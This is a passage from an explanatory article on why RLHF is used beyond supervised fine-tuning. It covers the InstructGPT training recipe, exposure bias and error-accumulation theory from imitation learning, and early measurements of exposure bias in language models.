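# Why RLHF is used: correcting exposure bias, exceeding human demonstrations, and the reward model as automated feedback

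## What is RLHF, and what are its two goals?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. People compare answers the model has written, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and the original model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and usually start from a model that has already learned to imitate answers written by humans.

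That imitation step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is simpler and much cheaper than RLHF. Researchers give two reasons for going further, even when the human answers are good and the model copies them well. First, a model that has only imitated has never practised continuing its own text, which it has to do in use. Second, the human answers may fall short of the best possible, in which case a model that imitates them perfectly could still improve.

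### The three stages of training

The RLHF Book, an online textbook, presents a recipe from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as canonical. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this recipe to turn GPT-3, a model trained to predict the next word of internet text, into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

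In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said that GPT-3, if asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might respond with the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. Fortune (2022) described GPT-3 as liable to produce more phrases like the request. GPT-3 had been trained to continue webpages, where such a request might well appear in a list of similar ones.

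In **supervised fine-tuning** (SFT), a contractor reads the Moon prompt and writes a good answer, called a demonstration, such as two short sentences about astronauts and a rocket. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and the SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. Training on the demonstrations raises the probability that the model gives to each word of the human answers. Afterwards, the model responds to the Moon prompt with something that resembles an explanation for a child.

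**Reward modelling.** The fine-tuned model writes several answers to the Moon prompt. One might be short and correct, another might use the word "trajectory", and a third might put the landing in the wrong decade. A contractor then ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. A separate model, the reward model, learns from these rankings to give higher numbers to the answers people preferred. Ranking requires the contractor to recognise a good answer but not to write one.

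**Reinforcement learning.** The model receives the Moon prompt again, with no human answer or ranking attached. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the PPO (proximal policy optimisation) algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage used about 31,000 prompts, none with human labels. A KL penalty reduces the reward as the model's probabilities move away from those of its SFT version, which limits how far the model can change to raise its score. InstructGPT's answer, as Leike reported it to Axios, was that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them home for everyone to see.

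Developers can repeat the last two stages, with people comparing answers from the newest model. But Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from the SFT models and only some from models trained with reinforcement learning.

Contractors consistently liked plain GPT-3 least, GPT-3 with a carefully built prompt somewhat better, the SFT model better again, and the model with all three stages best. So SFT accounts for much of the improvement, and reinforcement learning adds to it. The ranking doesn't show why reinforcement learning helps, because practice on its own text and a target higher than the demonstrations would each improve the model's answers.

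RLHF is now only one part of this late phase of training. The RLHF Book, which describes the field as of 2026, lists it alongside SFT and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This newer method scores outputs using a check such as a unit test or a known answer.

### What supervised fine-tuning optimises

Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a chain of decisions. At each step, the model takes the prompt and the text so far, together called the prefix, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The rule that turns prefixes into probabilities is called the policy. The model then picks a token and adds it to the prefix for the next decision.

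SFT adjusts the policy to maximise the average log-probability of the demonstrated tokens:

$$J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the human answer to it, both drawn from the set of demonstrations $D$. The answer has $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is the part before token $t$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$. Suppose a demonstration starts "People went to" and the policy gives these three tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. Their natural logarithms are −2.30, −0.69 and −0.22, and the average is −1.07. Training pushes this average up towards zero, which it would reach if the policy gave every demonstrated token a probability of one.

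The important part of the formula is $y_{<t}$, the earlier tokens, which in training come from the demonstration. The policy in the example gave "People" a probability of only 0.1, and it may have strongly favoured "Once". Training lowers the probability of "Once" and moves on to the next token with "People" in place, as if the policy had chosen it. The policy therefore never has to continue an answer that starts with "Once" during training, although it must do so in use whenever it picks that word.

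Training of this kind is open-loop: the model always receives recorded prefixes, whatever it would have written itself. In closed-loop training the model writes the text, continues from what it wrote, and gets feedback on the result. The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF is closed-loop, and its objective (leaving out the KL penalty) is

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

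where $r$ is the score from the reward model. Chaudhari and colleagues compare the two objectives, and they differ in two ways. In SFT the answer $y$ comes from an expert, while in reinforcement learning it comes from the policy. The expert's answers are also all examples to copy, whereas the policy's own answers include bad ones, and a low score on a bad answer is information that SFT never supplies.

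A higher value of the SFT objective also does not always mean better answers. After one pass through the demonstrations, Ouyang and colleagues' SFT models began to do worse at predicting demonstrations held out of training, which is usually the point to stop. But further passes improved people's ratings of the answers, and the team trained for sixteen passes in total.

### Correcting exposure bias

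Exposure bias is the mismatch between the text a model learns to continue in training, which humans wrote, and the text it must continue in use, which it wrote itself. If the model tells the six-year-old that the landing took place in 1959, it must then continue from a false sentence, which careful demonstrators would rarely have left in their answers. Small errors may then grow as the answer gets longer. To correct this bias, a developer trains the model on the kind of text it will meet in use and gives it feedback on how the continuation turns out.

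Two other problems tend to get mixed up with this one.

The first of these confusions is between exposure bias and failure on unfamiliar prompts. When a prompt is unlike anything in the training data, the model may fail from the first token, before it has written any text of its own. Exposure bias can appear from the second token onwards, even on a prompt from the training set. Chaudhari and colleagues list the huge range of possible prompts as a separate difficulty of text generation, because it requires the policy to generalise. InstructGPT, for example, sometimes followed instructions in other languages although its data was over 96% English. This shows some generalisation to unfamiliar prompts, but not how the model copes with its own mistakes. Training on a wider set of prompts helps with unfamiliar requests, but under SFT the prefixes are still human-written, so exposure bias remains.

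Social bias, meaning stereotyped or unfair treatment of groups of people, is a different problem from exposure bias. A model could continue its own text well and still reproduce the prejudices in its training data. The InstructGPT results are consistent with this. Reinforcement learning trained the model on its own outputs, but Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement over GPT-3 on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two tests for social stereotypes. Toxic outputs did fall by about 25% when the prompt asked the model to be respectful. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites work that found ChatGPT models more politically biased after RLHF, though the exact cause is unclear.

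### Exceeding the demonstrations

The other goal is to train a policy whose answers are better, on average, than the demonstrations. An ideal imitator writes good and weak answers in the same proportions as the people it imitates, so its average quality equals theirs. RLHF can exceed that average because, according to Casper and colleagues, identifying good behaviour is easier than demonstrating it. A contractor who could not write the best explanation of the Moon landing for a child might still pick it out from nine candidates.

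"Better" here means preferred by the people doing the comparing. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own contractors and researchers, and they do not claim to have captured human values in general.

Exceeding human demonstrations is a separate goal from correcting exposure bias, because either problem can occur without the other. Suppose a model matched its demonstrators' probabilities exactly on every prefix. Its text would be just like theirs, so it would have no exposure bias, but it would also be no better than they are. If the demonstrators were flawless and the model copied them slightly wrongly, there would be nothing to exceed, but the model's own errors could still lead it to make more. Real systems have both imperfect demonstrators and imperfect copying, so it is hard to tell from a better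 score which problem RLHF has solved.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set one of RLHF's two goals, exceeding human demonstrations, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Working with simulated robots and Atari games, they wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but may be unable to perform it. Their example is a robot with many joints and a very non-human body, which no person could steer through the right movements. They also wanted people without expertise to be able to teach the system in little time. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, though it was unclear how to write a reward for that movement by hand.

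Their case for the method does not involve exposure bias because their system had no imitation stage. It learned from its own behaviour from the start, so there was no gap between training and use. The gap became an issue when researchers applied the method to language models, which had first been trained by imitation.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI paper on summarising Reddit posts, includes both reasons among three causes of the mismatch between imitation and quality. First, imitation pushes a model to give probability to all human demonstrations, including poor ones. Second, the model's own text differs from the text it trained on, which can make its output worse. Stiennon and colleagues expected RLHF to matter most for long outputs, where this shift can cause trouble. Third, the SFT objective does not separate important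 errors, such as made-up facts, from trivial ones, such as the choice between two synonyms, while a reward for the whole answer can weigh them differently. This third cause belongs under neither goal, so some of what RLHF gains over SFT might have little to do with exposure bias or weak demonstrations.

The table below lists claims about how three training methods relate to the two goals. Inverse reinforcement learning, in the middle row, infers from demonstrations the reward the demonstrators seem to pursue, then trains a policy on it.

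| Method | Human data | Can it correct exposure bias? | Can it exceed the demonstrations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations | No | No |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations | Yes | No |
| RLHF | Comparisons, usually after SFT on demonstrations | Yes | Yes |

At least one of these claims about what each method can do in principle is too strong. Stiennon and colleagues report that on a collection of news articles, a supervised model, T5, wrote better summaries than the human references when it was limited to its most likely words, largely by copying from the article. The references were weak, and contractors preferred even the article's first three sentences to them. A model trained to imitate people can therefore sometimes beat poor demonstrations if its settings filter out the demonstrators' less typical choices.

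The "yes" in the bottom right corner is the least certain entry, and the size of the effect in practice is unclear. To exceed the demonstrations, RLHF needs a reward model that is accurate about answers better than those the demonstrators wrote. The demonstrations must also leave room for improvement, and developers try to make them as good as possible. OpenAI chose its contractors with a screening test and, according to its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), gave them written instructions and direct feedback on specific examples. The better the demonstrations are, the less RLHF can add beyond correcting exposure bias.

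## Why can small errors grow when a model continues its own text?

The effect of exposure bias depends on what the model does after its first mistake. The mistake does little harm if the model gets back on track within a few tokens, but if one mistake makes the next more likely, the damage grows with the length of the answer. Most of the theory comes from robotics and game playing, where researchers call the same training method behaviour cloning. The theory gives a reason to expect errors to grow quickly, and also conditions under which they don't.

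### Teacher forcing and scheduled sampling

Teacher forcing is an older name for open-loop training on recorded text. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) traces it to Williams and Zipser (1989). The method is convenient because the recorded text always contains the correct next word.

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named the mismatch that teacher forcing creates "exposure bias" in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, to summarise text, translate it and caption images. They also objected that the model was scored one word at a time during training, although people judge the whole sentence.

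A few months earlier, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) had described the same mismatch and proposed a remedy in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. At each position in a training text, the model receives the real previous word with probability $p$, and otherwise a word sampled from its own predictions. Either way, the target is the next word of the human text. At the start of training $p$ is one, which is plain teacher forcing. It then falls, so the model receives more of its own words as training continues.

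The method worked, at least on short outputs. On image captions, it raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 28.8 with teacher forcing to 30.6, and an entry that used it won a 2015 captioning competition. A model that received only its own words from the start scored 11.2 because it never learned the task. But Bengio and colleagues also tested a version that swapped in random words from the vocabulary, and it scored 29.2, which also beat teacher forcing. Random words gave more than half of the method's improvement on CIDEr, another overlap measure. So part of the benefit seems to come from practice with damaged prefixes, even when the damage doesn't resemble the model's own mistakes.

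Scheduled sampling can train a model toward the wrong next word, because the target comes from the same position in the human sentence whatever the model has written. Ranzato and colleagues give the example of the human sentence "I took a long walk". If the model has produced "I took a walk", the target is still the fifth word, "walk", so training pushes the model to write "walk" twice.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that this problem is systematic. His proof uses sequences of two symbols. As an illustration, suppose that half the texts in a set are "black cat" and half are "white dog", that the model already gets the first word right, and that $p$ is one half. When the model receives the real word "white", the target is "dog". When it receives "white" as its own sample, the human text is equally likely to begin with "black", so the target is "cat" half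 the time. Averaged over the coin flips, a perfectly trained model gives "cat" a probability of one quarter after "white", although no human wrote "white cat".

As $p$ falls to zero, the best second word under this objective stops depending on the first word. The method can therefore miss the true distribution even with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, which statisticians call inconsistency. Huszár speculated that scheduled sampling had done well in the competition because training stopped before reaching that point.

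Ranzato and colleagues avoided the problem by moving away from word-by-word targets. In their method, MIXER, the model gradually writes more of each sentence itself and is scored on how much the finished sentence overlaps with the human reference. They started from a teacher-forced model because a random one would have had almost no chance of finding a good sentence. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{40}$ possible ten-word sentences. MIXER beat teacher forcing on all three tasks, but it changed both the prefixes and the score, so we can't infer from its success how much harm exposure bias had been doing. RLHF also starts with imitation and then uses reinforcement learning, but it replaces the overlap score with a reward model.

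### How fast errors can accumulate

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the losses of a cloned policy can grow with the square of the length of the task. An extreme case shows where the square comes from. Suppose a policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step for as long as it has made no error, and after its first error every later step is wrong. Step $t$ is then wrong unless the policy has got all of the first $t$ steps right, so its chance of being wrong is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$. While $\varepsilon t$ is small, this is close to $\varepsilon t$. Adding up over $T$ steps gives the expected number of wrong steps:

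$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right]\;\approx\;\varepsilon\sum_{t=1}^{T}t\;\approx\;\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

The table below sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.001, one error per thousand steps, and compares this policy with one that repairs every error at once.

| Steps $T$ | Wrong steps without recovery | Approximation $\varepsilon T^2/2$ | Wrong steps with instant repair |
|---|---|---|---|
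| 100 | 4.9 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 500 | 1 |

Lengthening a run from 100 steps to 200 doubles the number of wrong steps if the policy repairs its errors, and nearly quadruples it if the policy doesn't. Without repair, the growth has begun to slow by 1,000 steps, because most runs have already gone wrong and each extra step can add at most one more error.

The general theorem covers any task where each step costs between zero and one. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as

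$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ is the student and $\pi^*$ is the expert. Here $\varepsilon$ is the student's average chance of disagreeing with the expert in states that the expert visits. To see why the bound holds, follow the student and the expert side by side. They stay in the same states until they first disagree, and the chance that they disagree at all within $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$. From then on the student can lose at most one point per step, so at most $T$ in total. Multiplying the two gives $T^2\varepsilon$. This is twice the $\varepsilon T^2/2$ of the extreme case, because it charges every first error as if it had happened at the very beginning.

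A bound like this is an upper limit, and many tasks will stay far below it. But Ross and colleagues note that errors do grow quadratically in some tasks, including an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a model learns to predict the next output from the correct previous one, as in teacher forcing. Kääriäinen's formula fits a process in which each slip flips the output between right and wrong, so a second slip undoes the first. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.001, the formula gives about 4.7 wrong steps out of 100 and 17.7 out of 200, almost as many as with no recovery. Recovery that depends on a second slip therefore helps little over a few hundred steps.

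Arora and colleagues applied the argument to text. They showed that teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with a particular choice of loss, which puts a language model's extra loss between $T\varepsilon$ (no accumulation) and $T^2\varepsilon$ (the worst case). Many next words may be acceptable, so disagreeing with one writer is not in itself an error. Their $\varepsilon$ instead measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of an ideal writer, on prefixes which that writer produced. For 200 tokens and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, the two limits are 0.2 and 40. In GPT-2, an early language model, they measured growth close to quadratic.

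### The chance of a flawless answer

A simpler, popular argument is that if each token is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, a whole answer of $T$ tokens is right with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, that is 82% for 200 tokens, 37% for 1,000 and less than 1% for 5,000. On this view, a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong, however small the error rate per token. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun (2023) and Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) for the speculation that growing errors are a fundamental limit of models that write token by token.

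The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token, but most tokens in real text are easy. Suppose an answer contains ten hard decisions, each with a 1% chance of error, and nothing else can go wrong. The answer is then flawless about 90% of the time, whether it has 200 tokens or 2,000. Applying the average error rate per token from the 200-token version to the 2,000-token version would give a prediction of only 37%. Errors also tend to cluster. If they all occur on the same 10% of prompts, at least 90% of answers are flawless at any length.

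The other assumption is that the model never corrects itself, so a single wrong token ruins the answer. A model that writes "1959" for the Moon landing and then "sorry, 1969" has failed under this assumption, but the six-year-old still gets the right date. Models that reason at length before they answer depend on correcting themselves in this way.

The $(1-\varepsilon)^T$ argument is also a poor guide to exposure bias. It gives the probability of completing $T$ steps without an error, and the prefix contains no errors until the first one occurs. The formula therefore doesn't depend on what the model does after an error, which is what the quadratic bound is about. In the table above, the policy with instant repair and the policy that never recovers both have an 82% chance of a flawless 200-step run. They differ only in how bad the other 18% of runs are, so closed-loop practice could help a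 model a great deal without changing $(1-\varepsilon)^T$.

### Expert labels for the learner's own states

When a learner reaches states the expert never visited, the obvious remedy is to have the expert say what to do there. Ross and colleagues made this into an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner first trains on a recording of the expert performing the task. Then the learner performs the task, and the expert records the right action for each state the learner reached. The learner trains again on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats.

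Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, among other tasks. An expert driver's laps would rarely show the view from the edge of the track, so a policy cloned from them has few examples of how to recover when it drifts there. DAgger collects many of those views from the learner's own early laps and pairs each with the expert's correction.

The improved guarantee is

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon$$

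where $\varepsilon$ is now the student's chance of disagreeing with the expert in states that the student itself visits. The factor $u$ measures recoverability, and later work writes it as $\mu$. It is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a track with a wide verge the expert is back on the road in a few steps, so $u$ is a small number. On a cliff road one wrong turn can cost every remaining step. Then $u$ is about $T$ and the bound is back to $T^2\varepsilon$. For 200 steps and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, the extra cost is at most 0.2 if $u$ is one, 1 if $u$ is five, and 40 if $u$ is 200.

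So DAgger helps only to the extent that mistakes can be repaired, and even an ideal expert can't repair some of them. The $\varepsilon$ in its bound is also likely to be harder to keep small than the $\varepsilon$ for plain imitation, because the learner has to agree with the expert across a wider and stranger range of situations. The number of rounds needed for the guarantee grows roughly in proportion to $uT$, and each round requires new labels from the expert.

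How easily an error in text can be repaired depends on what the reader cares about. A good writer continuing from the false Moon date could correct it in half a sentence. But in a legal filing, or in a command that a computer runs as soon as the model writes it, one wrong token could be impossible to repair.

DAgger also takes a lot of human work when applied to language, because a person would have to read thousands of half-finished answers and supply the next word of each. In Super Mario Bros., another of its test tasks, the expert was a planning program that could label any number of states. Ranzato and colleagues call it generally intractable to compute the best next word after words the model has chosen. Scheduled sampling avoids this by using the original human text as if it were the expert's advice, which produces the doubled "walk". RLHF's judgements of whole answers take less work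 to collect than DAgger's labels, but they give much less information about which token was at fault.

### When imitation alone is enough

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed how small training makes that rate, and their result is much more favourable to plain imitation. They found that offline imitation from recorded demonstrations does as well in the worst case as online imitation with an expert on call. This result assumes that the student trains with log loss, as in SFT, and shares one set of parameters across all steps. It also assumes that the expert is realizable, meaning that the student can represent its behaviour exactly.

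Rohatgi and colleagues, who include Foster and Block, restate the central step. A policy's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so maximising the sum of the log-probabilities means choosing the policy under which the complete demonstrations are most likely. That is maximum likelihood, a method for which statisticians already had guarantees. Suppose the student comes from a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies and trains on $n$ demonstrations. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

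$$D_{\mathrm H}^2(\hat\pi,\pi^*)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $D_{\mathrm H}$ is the Hellinger distance between the student's whole answers and the expert's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The length of the answer, $T$, appears nowhere.

This limits how much quality the student can lose. If an answer's reward ranges from zero to $R$, the student's average reward falls short of the expert's by at most $R\,D_{\mathrm H}$. The limit is tighter if the expert would always write the same answer to a given prompt. The chance that the student departs from that answer at one or more tokens is then at most $D_{\mathrm H}^2$, so the shortfall is at most $R\,D_{\mathrm H}^2$. If $b$ is the right-hand side of the inequality above, the limits are as follows.

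| Reward | Deterministic expert (one fixed answer per prompt) | Stochastic expert (answers vary) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse: one grade for the whole answer, $R=1$ | $b$ | $\sqrt{b}$ |
| Dense: up to one point per token, $R=T$ | $Tb$ | $T\sqrt{b}$ |

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and a $\delta$ of 1%, $b$ is about 0.0037 and its square root is about 0.061. If the whole text gets a single grade, a student of a deterministic expert would lose at most 0.0037 of that grade, whatever the text's length. If each of 200 tokens can earn one point, the student would lose at most 0.74 of the 200 points. For a student of a stochastic expert, these limits rise to 0.061 of the grade and about 12 points. Halving them takes four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for a deterministic expert. Rohatgi and colleagues note that tighter limits, which depend on variance,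 are possible.

None of these limits grows with the square of the answer's length. The dense ones grow in proportion to the length, but only because a longer answer has more points to lose.

This result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's, although the two appear to conflict. With shared parameters, one 200-token demonstration gives the student 200 examples to learn from, so longer demonstrations lower the error rate per token, $\varepsilon$. In the deterministic example, the chance of any departure over the whole answer is at most 0.0037, or about 0.000018 per token. With that value, $T^2\varepsilon$ is 0.74, the same as before. The formula still contains $T^2$, but the smaller $\varepsilon$ cancels one factor of $T$. If the student instead had separate parameters for each position, each set would learn from only one token per demonstration. The logarithm of the number of candidate policies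 would be about $T$ times as large, and quadratic growth would return for dense rewards.

Language models satisfy some of these conditions, since SFT uses log loss and a modern language model applies the same parameters at every position. But the experts are stochastic. InstructGPT's contractors would each explain the Moon landing in different words, so the weaker column of the table applies.

Realizability is the most doubtful condition. A contractor might look up a date that the model cannot know, or draw on experience that never reached the training data. The theorem's limit is also of little use for a large network. For a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, the natural logarithm of the number of possible settings is about 11 billion. With only about 13,000 demonstration prompts, as in InstructGPT, this crude count gives no guarantee. A finer count might give one, especially since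 fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model and may not move far from it. For now, the theorem is better evidence of how errors depend on length than of how large they are in any real system.

It also compares worst cases. On the hardest problems that meet the conditions, being able to query an expert brings no improvement, but a particular task may be easier, and feedback on the learner's own states might then help. The guarantee is only that the learner comes close to the expert, so it does not address RLHF's other goal of exceeding the demonstrations.

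### When the model cannot represent its teachers

Rohatgi and colleagues dropped the assumption of realizability. Their student is misspecified, so no setting of its parameters reproduces the expert exactly. A small model that imitates a much larger one is a common case, and so perhaps is any model of limited capacity trained on the range of text found on the internet. The best one can ask is that training should pick a policy nearly as close to the expert as the best available one. They write this as

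$$D_{\mathrm H}^2(\hat\pi,\pi^*)\;\le\;C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_{\mathrm H}^2(\pi,\pi^*)+\text{(an error that vanishes with more data)}$$

If $C$ is one, the trained student is as close to the expert as its abilities allow. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that for ordinary next-token training $C$ can grow in proportion to $T$, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the expert has one fixed answer per prompt, 200 tokens long, and training selects whichever of two policies has the lower log loss. Policy A copies the expert perfectly on 999 prompts out of 1,000, but gives each correct token a probability of only 0.1 on the remaining one. Policy B gives each correct token a probability of 0.998 on every prompt. Averaged over prompts, the log loss per answer is 0.46 for A and 0.40 for B, so B is selected. But B departs from the expert's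 answer on 33% of prompts, while A does so on only one in a thousand. With 1,000-token answers, B would depart on 86% of prompts and still have the lower log loss.

This happens because log loss adds up over tokens without limit. A's one failure adds 200 large penalties, although an answer that has already gone wrong can't get 200 times worse. If the better policy gives zero probability to even one token that the expert uses, its log loss is infinite, which rules it out altogether.

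Huszár had already attributed the bad samples to the training objective rather than to unfamiliar prefixes. He argued that when a model is too simple for its data, maximum likelihood pushes it to cover everything people wrote, even if it then also produces things nobody would write. On his account, exposing the model to its own text would help only if the objective also changed, as it does in RLHF.

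Rohatgi and colleagues also showed that this growth is avoidable in principle. They used a statistical technique called the $\rho$-estimator, which compares the probabilities that candidate policies give to entire answers and caps how much any one answer can count. In the example above, the cap would stop the one bad prompt from outweighing the other 999, and A would win. With this method, $C$ stays below a constant at any length. The method uses the same recorded demonstrations as SFT and needs no fresh samples or further questions to the expert, so the demonstrations already contain the information needed to avoid growing errors, but SFT doesn't make full use of it. However, the $\rho$-estimator has to search for the policy that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for large models.

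Fixes that need less computation have limits. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any method built from separate losses for each step has cases in which $C$ grows at least in proportion to $T$. This applies even to some interactive methods, such as forward training, a forerunner of DAgger that trains a separate policy for each step on the states reached by the policies for earlier steps. So training a model on states it reaches itself doesn't always remove the growth if the feedback still comes one token at a time.

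I would not lean on that last theorem too hard, and neither do its authors.

The student in its proof has no shared parameters, and its best available policy differs from the expert by only $2^{-T}$. For 100 tokens, that is less than one part in $10^{30}$, which is negligible even if it grows a hundredfold. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this caveat. Their result for ordinary log loss doesn't depend on such tiny differences, so it is the better reason to worry about SFT.

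They also looked for a better algorithm that would run in reasonable time, using a simplified language model with fixed features. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can bring $C$ down to a constant for this model. With a vocabulary of two tokens, extra computation can reduce $C$ somewhat, to about $T/K$ for any fixed number $K$.

According to *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025), closed-loop training by inverse reinforcement learning has its own worst case, in which the learner may have to explore every path through the task to find the one that earns a reward. Efficient versions therefore restart the learner from states in the expert's demonstrations. RLHF instead narrows the search by starting from an SFT model that already writes plausible answers.

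### What only experiments can settle

For a real chatbot, the theory allows anything from no accumulation of errors to quadratic growth. Much depends on how well the model recovers after it writes something false. A model trained with teacher forcing may learn to recover, since human text contains many examples of people correcting themselves. But the mistakes in those examples are human ones, and the model's own mistakes may look different.

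The size of the misspecification is also unknown. If a large model can represent its demonstrators almost exactly, the results of Foster, Block and Misra suggest that more demonstrations would provide much of the benefit of practice on its own text. If it can't, SFT may settle on a policy like B, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not change which policy it learns. A model's training loss doesn't measure either quantity, because it is computed only on human-written prefixes. Measuring them requires letting the model write and comparing how it continues its own text with how it continues a person's.

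## How much does exposure bias harm language models in practice?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, compared how a model continues its own text with how it continues a person's, and found only a small difference. In 2022, Arora and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that errors accumulated as the model generated more text. Both groups used models that are tiny by current standards, so their numbers are mostly of historical interest. But part of the disagreement comes from how they measured exposure bias, and newer studies face the same measurement problem.

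### Two early measurements

Tianxing He and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles. They gave it the first 20 tokens of an article, then a prefix of 20 to 60 tokens from either the article or the model's own output, and had it write 20 more. They scored the new tokens for overlap with real text and for variety, and divided the score after human prefixes by the score after the model's own. The ratio was almost always within 1% of one, and it didn't rise with longer prefixes.

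Paid raters also found little difference in quality, giving continuations of 60-token prefixes an average of 3.61 out of five when a human wrote the prefix and 3.59 when the model did. The gap was larger, about 3%, for how well the continuation fitted the prefix, though a muddled prefix is also harder to fit.

A second test looked at the model's probabilities. Let $e_t$ be the average distance between the model's probabilities for token $t$ and the true ones. He and colleagues computed

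$$\text{EB-C}=\frac{e_t^{\text{own}}}{e_t^{\text{expert}}}$$

where the model's own text precedes token $t$ in the numerator and the expert's text precedes it in the denominator. Nobody knows the true probabilities for human writing, so the 16-layer model played the expert and a 4-layer model learned from its output. The ratio came out between 1.00 and 1.03, again with no upward trend. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of the prefix, it jumped to about 1.9, so the test could detect damage.

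The model's text also improved as it got further from the shuffled prefix. He and colleagues called this self-recovery and suspected that it keeps ordinary errors from accumulating. They also acknowledged a weakness in their tests. A model that picks every word independently of the preceding text would pass perfectly, because no prefix can affect it.

Arora and colleagues tested the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. Their expert was a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia. They used 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens and let the text run to 512. Their error measure was the KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the expert's probability for a token and the model's. They added it up over the whole text and computed the excess accumulated error:

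$$\%\text{ExAccErr}=100\times\left(\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t^{\text{own}}}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t^{\text{expert}}}-1\right)$$

If a model's errors add up to 50 on the expert's prefixes and 70 on its own, the excess is 40%. The results depended heavily on decoding, the rule that picks each token from the model's probabilities.

| Decoding method | Excess accumulated error | Repeated four-token sequences |
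|---|---|---|
| Greedy (always the most probable token) | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search (looks for the most probable text) | 70% | 81% |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling from flattened probabilities (temperature 1.2) | 25% | 16% |
| Sampling from the 100 most probable tokens | 35% | 17% |
| Nucleus sampling (drops the least probable tokens) | 49% | 22% |
| Human text | – | 3% |

The excess grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text, so Arora and colleagues described the total as growing near-quadratically. The excess was still tiny compared with the worst case, since the quadratic bound would allow an excess of 49,900% for 500 tokens.

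They also argued that perplexity, the standard score for language models, doesn't capture this accumulation. Perplexity is computed from the average loss on human-written prefixes, so almost by definition its logarithm correlated strongly (0.9997) with the error per token on those prefixes. Its correlation with the error on the model's own prefixes was only 0.40. They measured these correlations across text lengths rather than across models, so a model with lower perplexity might still accumulate less error.

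### Why the two results differ

EB-C is a ratio of errors at one position, while the excess accumulated error is a ratio of summed errors, minus one. If EB-C were 1.02 at every position, the excess would be 2% at any length. The difference in formulas alone therefore can't explain the gap between 2% and the 39% that Arora and colleagues found with plain sampling. Plain sampling was also He and colleagues' main decoding method.

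Length explains some of the difference. If the excess rises in a straight line to 39% at 512 tokens, it is just under 5% at 60 tokens, close to He and colleagues' figures. But they also tried 100-token prefixes and saw no growth.

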